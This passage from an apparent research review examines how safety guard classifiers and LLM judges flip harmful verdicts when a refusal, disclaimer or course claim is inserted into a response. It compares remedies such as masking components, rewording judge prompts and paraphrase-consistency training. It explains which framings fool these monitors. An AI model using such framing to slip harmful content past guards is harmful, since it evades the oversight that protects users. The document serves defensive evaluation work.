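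The masks also helped at positions not used in the search. On WildGuardTest, the average fell from 7.66% to 2.28% for refusals in the middle of the response and from 12.17% to 2.82% for those at the end. Feng and colleagues conclude that the flips at different positions depend partly on the same components. The results varied by guard, and the larger Llama Guard 3 still lost 9.39% with refusals at the end of Aegis2 Test responses, compared with 0.76% at the start.

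The table shows how the masks affected each guard on WildGuardTest. The counts of harmful responses caught (out of 282) and false alarms (out of 1,406 unharmful responses) are calculated from the published recall and F1 scores on text without an inserted refusal.

| Guard model | DFR@3 before | DFR@3 after | Caught before | Caught after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
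| WildGuard 7B | 37.72% | 2.85% | 190 | 203 | 29 | 47 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.71% | 11.70% | 209 | 216 | 42 | 70 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 15.96% | 8.51% | 213 | 220 | 42 | 44 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.09% | 0.35% | 181 | 218 | 79 | 168 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.38% | 0.35% | 176 | 218 | 37 | 90 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.87% | 0.35% | 216 | 207 | 68 | 75 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.03% | 0.00% | 229 | 232 | 69 | 72 |

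Every guard raised more false alarms after masking. Across the seven guards, the masks added 100 correct detections and 200 false alarms. The average F1 fell by only 0.30 points because the extra detections made up for the extra false alarms.

The tradeoff is clearest in the larger Llama Guard 3. Its precision fell from 83% (176 of 213) to 71% (218 of 308), and its false positive rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. In a live product, where almost all responses are harmless, this would mean blocking more than twice as many harmless responses.

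A guard that is more likely to call any response harmful will also flip less often when someone adds a refusal, because its verdicts start further from the borderline. Part of the fall in DFR@3 could therefore be a general shift towards "harmful", and there is reason to expect such a shift from the method itself. As the paper's main text defines the loss, every example that trains the copy under 1 − M has "unharmful" as its target verdict. That copy could do well just by collecting components that push towards "unharmful", whether or not they respond to refusals. Removing those components would then make the guard stricter about everything.

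The results for neutral sentences support the same conclusion. Before masking, neutral sentences flipped an average of 4.16% of verdicts across these seven guards. After masking, refusals flipped fewer than that, 3.44%. A repair that affected only refusals would probably have left in place the instability that neutral text also causes.

The shift can't explain all of the mask's effect, though. WildGuard went from losing about 106 harmful responses to losing about eight, and it gained only 18 false alarms and 13 detections. Qwen3Guard 8B stopped flipping with three extra false alarms, and GuardReasoner 8B roughly halved its flips with two. A small general shift would be unlikely to have such a large effect on WildGuard, because Tasawong and colleagues found that its prompt verdicts are extremely confident whether right or wrong. For the two Llama Guard models, which gained far more false alarms,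 a stricter threshold might do much of what the mask did.

Someone could test this by lowering the original guard's threshold until it raised as many false alarms as the masked one, then inserting refusals into both sets of responses. Karne does something similar for requests, setting every monitor to flag 1% of harmless conversations before comparing the monitors.

The choice of components also matters. Feng and colleagues tried masking only heads or only neurons in WildGuard. Masking heads alone left DFR@3 at 16.01%. Masking neurons alone brought it to zero but cut recall on unedited responses from 67.38% to 30.14% and F1 from 75.85% to 41.56%. The zero means little, because a guard that catches so few harmful responses has few detections left to lose. The neuron-only mask also removed 15.4% of WildGuard's neurons, compared with 8.6% in the joint mask, so its size may explain part of the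 damage.

### Whether the masks would work on other refusals

After masking, Feng and colleagues tested the guards with new positions and new datasets but the same three refusal cues they had used to find the components. They had tried three other refusals on the original guards, but they report no results for those on the masked ones. One of those three had flipped more of Qwen3Guard's verdicts than the main cues did together, so the omission matters. The masks may have removed a general reaction to refusals or only the reaction to the three main cues.

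Success at other positions doesn't show whether the masks generalize to other wording, because the words were the same. The best evidence that they do is indirect. The masks contain only a few components, which probably can't store much that is specific to three sentences. But two of the three sentences are close variants of each other, and WildGuard's training data repeats both often enough for a model to treat them as fixed phrases.

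### Recognising real refusals without the shortcut

A guard that stopped recognising refusals would also be useless for measuring how often a chatbot refuses, so Feng and colleagues checked the five guards that output a separate refusal label. On unedited responses, the F1 for refusals changed by at most 2.11 points, and the average fell from 87.06 to 86.58. The share of harmful responses whose refusal label was flipped from "compliance" to "refusal" by at least one inserted cue fell from an average of 25.27% to 7.66%. They conclude that the shortcut and legitimate refusal recognition can be partly separated.

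The claim is fair as a statement about what is possible. If a guard used exactly the same components for both jobs, no mask could remove one and keep the other. But the search included 75 real refusals and penalized errors on them, so it was looking for a mask that spares refusal recognition. Finding one doesn't mean that the unmodified guard does the two jobs separately. Feng and colleagues also don't compare their masks with random ones of the same size, which would show how easily these guards lose refusal recognition in general.

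Real refusals are also an easy test. A response that only declines contains many signals besides one stock sentence, so a guard could lose its sensitivity to that sentence and still classify the response correctly. WildGuard's F1 stayed stable, but the share of real refusals it missed rose from 2.0% to 6.9%, while it became better at recognising compliance. The mask made it less likely to label responses as refusals as well as less likely to label them unharmful, which suggests that the two classifications still depend partly on the same internal features.

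Qwen3Guard 8B provides stronger support. After masking, none of the three refusals flipped its harm verdict on any response, but at least one of them still flipped its refusal label on 8.22% of responses, so the guard was still detecting refusals. This is the desired behaviour, because a refusal followed by compliance should not change the harm verdict, even if the correct refusal label would be "compliance".

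Writing the refusal label cannot have caused the flips, because the guard writes its verdict first. The instructions in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* put the safety verdict on the first line and the refusal label on the third. They also define a safe response as one without prohibited content, and make no exception for a response that also refuses. The effect of an inserted refusal on the verdict must therefore come from the guard's training and occur before it writes its first word.

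## Changes that made classifiers less sensitive to framing

Feng and colleagues switched off parts of a guard, and Aegis2 added more varied safe responses to a guard's training data. Both methods require access to the model. A researcher who grades responses with GPT-4o-mini through an API has no such access, but can rewrite the grading prompt.

### A shorter grading prompt

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the same responses with two different prompts. Framing a response as a refusal that turns into a hypothetical flipped 58 correct verdicts (19.9%) with the longer prompt and five (1.7%) with the shorter one, which was in the style of StrongREJECT. The model, temperature and answer format were the same, so the prompt must account for the difference.

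It is less clear which part of the prompt makes the classifier less sensitive to framing. Zhou and colleagues credit the instruction to ignore tone, but the longer prompt contains both a similar instruction and a warning about refusals followed by compliance.

One difference is that the longer prompt has more text about refusal. Its first question is whether the response refuses, declines, deflects or avoids the request. It then lists what does not count as unsafe, including refusing, moralising and adding disclaimers, and a later sentence repeats that a response that only refuses is not unsafe. A harmful response that opens with a refusal partly matches these descriptions, and only one clause supports judging it unsafe. The shorter prompt also requires a yes or no on refusal, but it doesn't define refusal or list exceptions. Its only test is whether the response contains specific, convincing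 and actionable harmful content.

The judge also has to answer the refusal question first, with no room to reason. Once it has written that the response refuses, it may be more likely to answer "not unsafe". Both prompts use this order, so the order alone can't explain the gap, though it may make the longer prompt's emphasis on refusal more harmful. Zhou and colleagues didn't test removing the exceptions one at a time or putting the harm question first, though either test would be easy to run.

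The published flip rates imply that GPT-4o-mini judged about 260 of the 300 refusals correctly with either prompt, so the shorter prompt's steadier labels don't seem to come from labelling everything harmful. However, changing the prompt also changes the measured rate of harmful responses, which makes old and new scores hard to compare for anyone tracking a chatbot over time.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) uses a prompt that goes further and drops the refusal question. The judge answers only "safe" or "harmful", and the prompt states that disclaimers do not make actionable assistance safe. On 624 responses whose labels the researchers had reviewed, the judge missed 3 of 366 harmful responses and flagged 6 of 258 safe ones. The judge was very accurate, but nobody added frames to the responses, so the result doesn't show how much framing would change its verdicts.

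Models don't always follow a narrow definition of harm, either. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), one criterion classified content as unsafe only if it explicitly gave actionable procedural details, but some models still blocked requests that merely mentioned a harmful procedure. This is the opposite error to missing a harmful response because of its framing, but in both cases the models seem to judge by what generally looks dangerous instead of following the instruction.

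### Guards with fixed instructions

This remedy is mostly unavailable for guards such as WildGuard and GuardReasoner, which are designed to run with the instruction used in their training. Llama Guard 4 is an intermediate case, because its categories are part of its input. A developer could add a sentence to each category saying that harmful content is not excused by an opening refusal or a claim that it is for a course, but it is unclear whether Llama Guard 4 would follow it.

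Guards built to take a written policy are better candidates, although they don't always follow the policy faithfully. *LPG* (2026) presents such a guard and tests it with shuffled policies and with policies altered to change what counts as a violation, to check whether it applies the clauses or falls back on what it learned earlier about harm. LPG scored an F1 of 58.8 on these tests, the best of the models compared, against an average of 77.9 on two ordinary policy benchmarks. A developer who adds a rule about framing to a policy should test that the verdicts change.

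### Training a guard to score paraphrases alike

Pinneri and Louizos changed the guards themselves. They trained each of the six guards from their paraphrase test to give every wording of a response the same score, without using any human labels. The method turns the guard's safety scores for these wordings into a single target, p̂, and training makes this loss smaller:

L = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

Here n is the number of wordings and pᵢ is the score of wording i. The loss is an L1 loss, the average absolute distance from the target. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights, takes four passes over the data, and fits on one GPU with 32 GB of memory. The trained guard is no slower to run.

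The choice of target matters a great deal. The mean and the median are the obvious options, but Pinneri and Louizos propose a "skew-aware" target, which depends on whether a few scores lie far from the rest. The method first converts each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It then finds the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃, which divide the sorted values into four equal parts, and measures the skew:

skew = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2 × Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

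If the skew is positive, meaning a few wordings scored much safer than the others, the target is the 25th percentile of the scores. If it is negative, meaning a few wordings scored much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is the 40th percentile, slightly on the unsafe side of the median.

In a made-up example, one response has five scores: 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. The quartiles in log-odds are −0.85, −0.41 and 2.20, which gives a skew of 0.71. The target is therefore the 25th percentile, 0.30, and the loss is (0.10 + 0 + 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.65) / 5 = 0.29. The table compares the three targets for this response and for another with the opposite skew.

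| Scores of five wordings | Mean | Median | Skew-aware target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The first row shows how training towards the mean can make a guard worse. The guard labelled three of the five wordings unsafe, but the mean is above 0.5, so training would push all five towards "safe". Pinneri and Louizos found that the mean consistently moved scores upwards. Some guards ended up with no responses in the confidently unsafe group, which makes them consistent but not useful.

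The mean target lowered accuracy on BeaverTails by 0.7% for the larger guards and 1.3% for the smaller ones, and the median target lowered it by 0.6% and 1.5%. Pinneri and Louizos suggest that the median isn't cautious enough. The skew-aware target raised accuracy by 2.8% for the larger guards and 2.4% for the smaller ones.

The second row shows a weakness of the skew-aware target. If that response is harmful and the guard flagged it in only two of the five wordings, the target is still 0.70, so training would remove the two correct verdicts. Without labels, the method can only make a guard's verdicts consistent, and it tends to favor the verdict the guard already gave for most of the wordings.

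### How much the paraphrase training helped

With the skew-aware target, the average label flip rate fell by about 58%, from 36.1% to 14.9%. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose for five of the six guards. Pinneri and Louizos report an average gain of about 2.5% relative to each guard's starting accuracy, which is 1.6 percentage points.

The 58% figure makes the improvement look larger than it is, because it gives equal weight to the confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe groups, even though the guards score almost every response in this collection as safe. Pinneri and Louizos also report flip rates for just two groups, split at the 0.5 threshold. For responses scored unsafe, the average flip rate fell by about a third, from 68.1% to 44.7%. For those scored safe, it rose from 1.6% to 2.6%, with increases for five of the six guards. Because the safe group is so much larger, the total number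 of flips may have gone up.

The published rates for the smaller Llama Guard 3 support this suspicion. They are consistent with 31 flips among 39 responses scored unsafe before training and 32 among 87 after it, though the true counts could be multiples of these. If these counts are right, the flip rate halved because the guard scored more responses as unsafe, while the number of flips hardly changed.

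The training therefore probably made the guards stricter, as expected from a target that leans towards the unsafe side. This could explain part of the gain in accuracy. In the BeaverTails test set that Feng and colleagues used, 57% of the responses are harmful, so a stricter guard can score better without getting better at telling harmful responses from harmless ones. ShieldGemma's accuracy was below 50% both before and after training, while labelling every response harmful would score 57%.

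The results on unseen styles are more encouraging. Pinneri and Louizos trained the guards only on ordinary paraphrases, then retested them on pirate talk and the other showy styles. Among responses the guards had confidently called unsafe, the flip rate fell for all six guards, from an average of 47.9% to 23.5%. Four of the 18 flip rates rose, three of them for confidently safe responses. For example, the larger Granite Guardian's rate went from 18.9% to 26.9%.

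Training on imperfect paraphrases can also introduce errors. In the earlier example where "let nobody in" became a rule against *unauthorised* access, the larger Llama Guard 3 scored the reworded rule 0.90 before training and 0.44 afterwards. The guard is more consistent, but it now labels an ordinary security rule unsafe.

Frames would suit this kind of training better than paraphrases do. Each framed copy contains the original response word for word, so a developer could group several copies with the original without using a small model to check their meaning. The target could then be a human label, which would avoid reinforcing the guard's own mistakes. Pinneri and Louizos didn't try this. They also trained on short remarks about social groups, so it's hard to say whether the benefit would extend to a page of instructions that opens with a disclaimer.

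They also tested temperature scaling, which takes less compute and divides every log-odds value by the same positive number to make a guard less overconfident. It cut ShieldGemma 9B's flip rate in the ambiguous group from 50% to 3%, but only by moving responses between groups. It can't change any verdict, because dividing by a positive number never moves a score across 0.5. Comparisons of remedies should therefore count flips at the threshold the guard uses.

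### Reasoning before the verdict

A guard that writes out an analysis might detect harmful content despite a refusal. The evidence is mixed. Refusals often misled both GuardReasoner models, but no frame had much effect on gpt-oss-safeguard.

Those results come from different experiments, and the models also differ in size, training and instructions, so the comparison can't show whether reasoning made gpt-oss-safeguard steady. The two NVIDIA guards, which have similar training data, suggest that reasoning isn't the main factor. Only one of them reasons, but refusals had about the same small effect on both.

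Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested more directly whether reasoning helps. Na trained two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on GuardReasoner's 127,465 training examples, one with the written reasoning and one with only the labels. The average F1 over request harm, response harm and refusal was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it. Na estimates that a reasoning guard needs about 100 times as much computation as the paper's own small classifier, which scored 82.90.

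Na also found signs that guards decide before they reason. When he sampled a guard's reasoning again, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports 2.5% for text in a similar test. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a guard that reasons well would also reach the same verdict every time. Better evidence comes from a probe that Na fitted to the guard's activations at the moment of its verdict. The probe gave the same answer with nearly the same confidence when he applied it to activations from the start of the reasoning.

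If GuardReasoner's verdict is largely fixed before it writes its reasoning, an inserted refusal would mislead it much as it would a guard that doesn't reason. That fits the results, but Na didn't insert refusals, disclaimers or fictional framing into the responses. Reasoning might still help with framed responses even though guards with and without it scored equally on ordinary tests, because those tests may include few such responses.

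More reasoning by the same model has helped little in the closest available test. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, a version of She and colleagues' study of added Wikipedia documents, raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss models from the low setting and also tried a prompt that took the added documents into account. Both changes brought only marginal improvements. She and colleagues checked 150 of the flipped verdicts by hand, and 64% had changed from correct to wrong.

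Adding documents is different from framing, so gpt-oss-safeguard needs its own test on framed responses. *CourtGuard* (2026) set the model's reasoning level to medium. Running the same framed responses at every level would be easy and would hold the model and policy fixed.

The main drawback of written reasoning is delay. The speed comparisons in *RealGuard* imply that GuardReasoner 8B takes 0.7 to 0.9 seconds per item, and those in *LPG* imply about 4 seconds in a different set-up. RealGuard replaces the written analysis with a few internal steps and takes 57 milliseconds at the same size. Since refusals mislead guards with and without written reasoning, there is little reason to accept the delay for protection against framing until someone tests the effect of written reasoning with the other factors held fixed.

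### What new guards report

The 2026 papers on new guards mostly test other kinds of robustness. *RealGuard* reports results on 3,095 adversarial examples from three public test sets, and *LPG* tests changes to the policy. *GLiGuard* comes closest to testing fiction. In its error analysis, the main weakness among the real misses was harmful requests wrapped in role-play or elaborate stories. But these are users' requests, and a guard's performance on them may not predict how it handles a chatbot's story. None of these tests adds a frame to a response and counts the changed verdicts.

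### Publishing flip rates

Zhou and colleagues propose publishing flip rates beside safety scores, which would make such tests routine. This would give developers a number to improve, though it wouldn't fix a classifier.

Evaluations should report flip rates separately for each frame. Averaged over the six frames for harmful responses, GPT-4o-mini with the longer prompt flips 5.2% of its correct verdicts and Llama Guard 4 flips 4.7%. These averages are similar, but the refusal frame is the main problem for one classifier and the claimed-course frame is the main problem for the other. Someone choosing a classifier for a chatbot that often declines and then answers would want to know which one has the main problem with refusals.

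*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, makes the same case by reporting the errors of seven safety judges separately for each way of transforming a request. One of them, PolyGuard, labelled nearly all safe responses harmful for several role-play templates, and all seven missed most of the harmful responses written as acrostics. A single overall score would hide both problems.

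A useful report would also give the noise floor, the number of verdicts that changed in each direction, and the false positive rate on harmless answers with the same frames. A high false positive rate would suggest that the classifier resists frames only because it flags almost everything. Sample size also matters, because a classifier whose verdict flips on none of 50 responses could still have a true flip rate as high as about 6%.

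Once a set of frames is public, developers can train on it. A guard could then get a perfect score on the nine published frames and still fail on a new one. Evaluators could reduce this risk by writing some new frames for each test and releasing them only afterwards.
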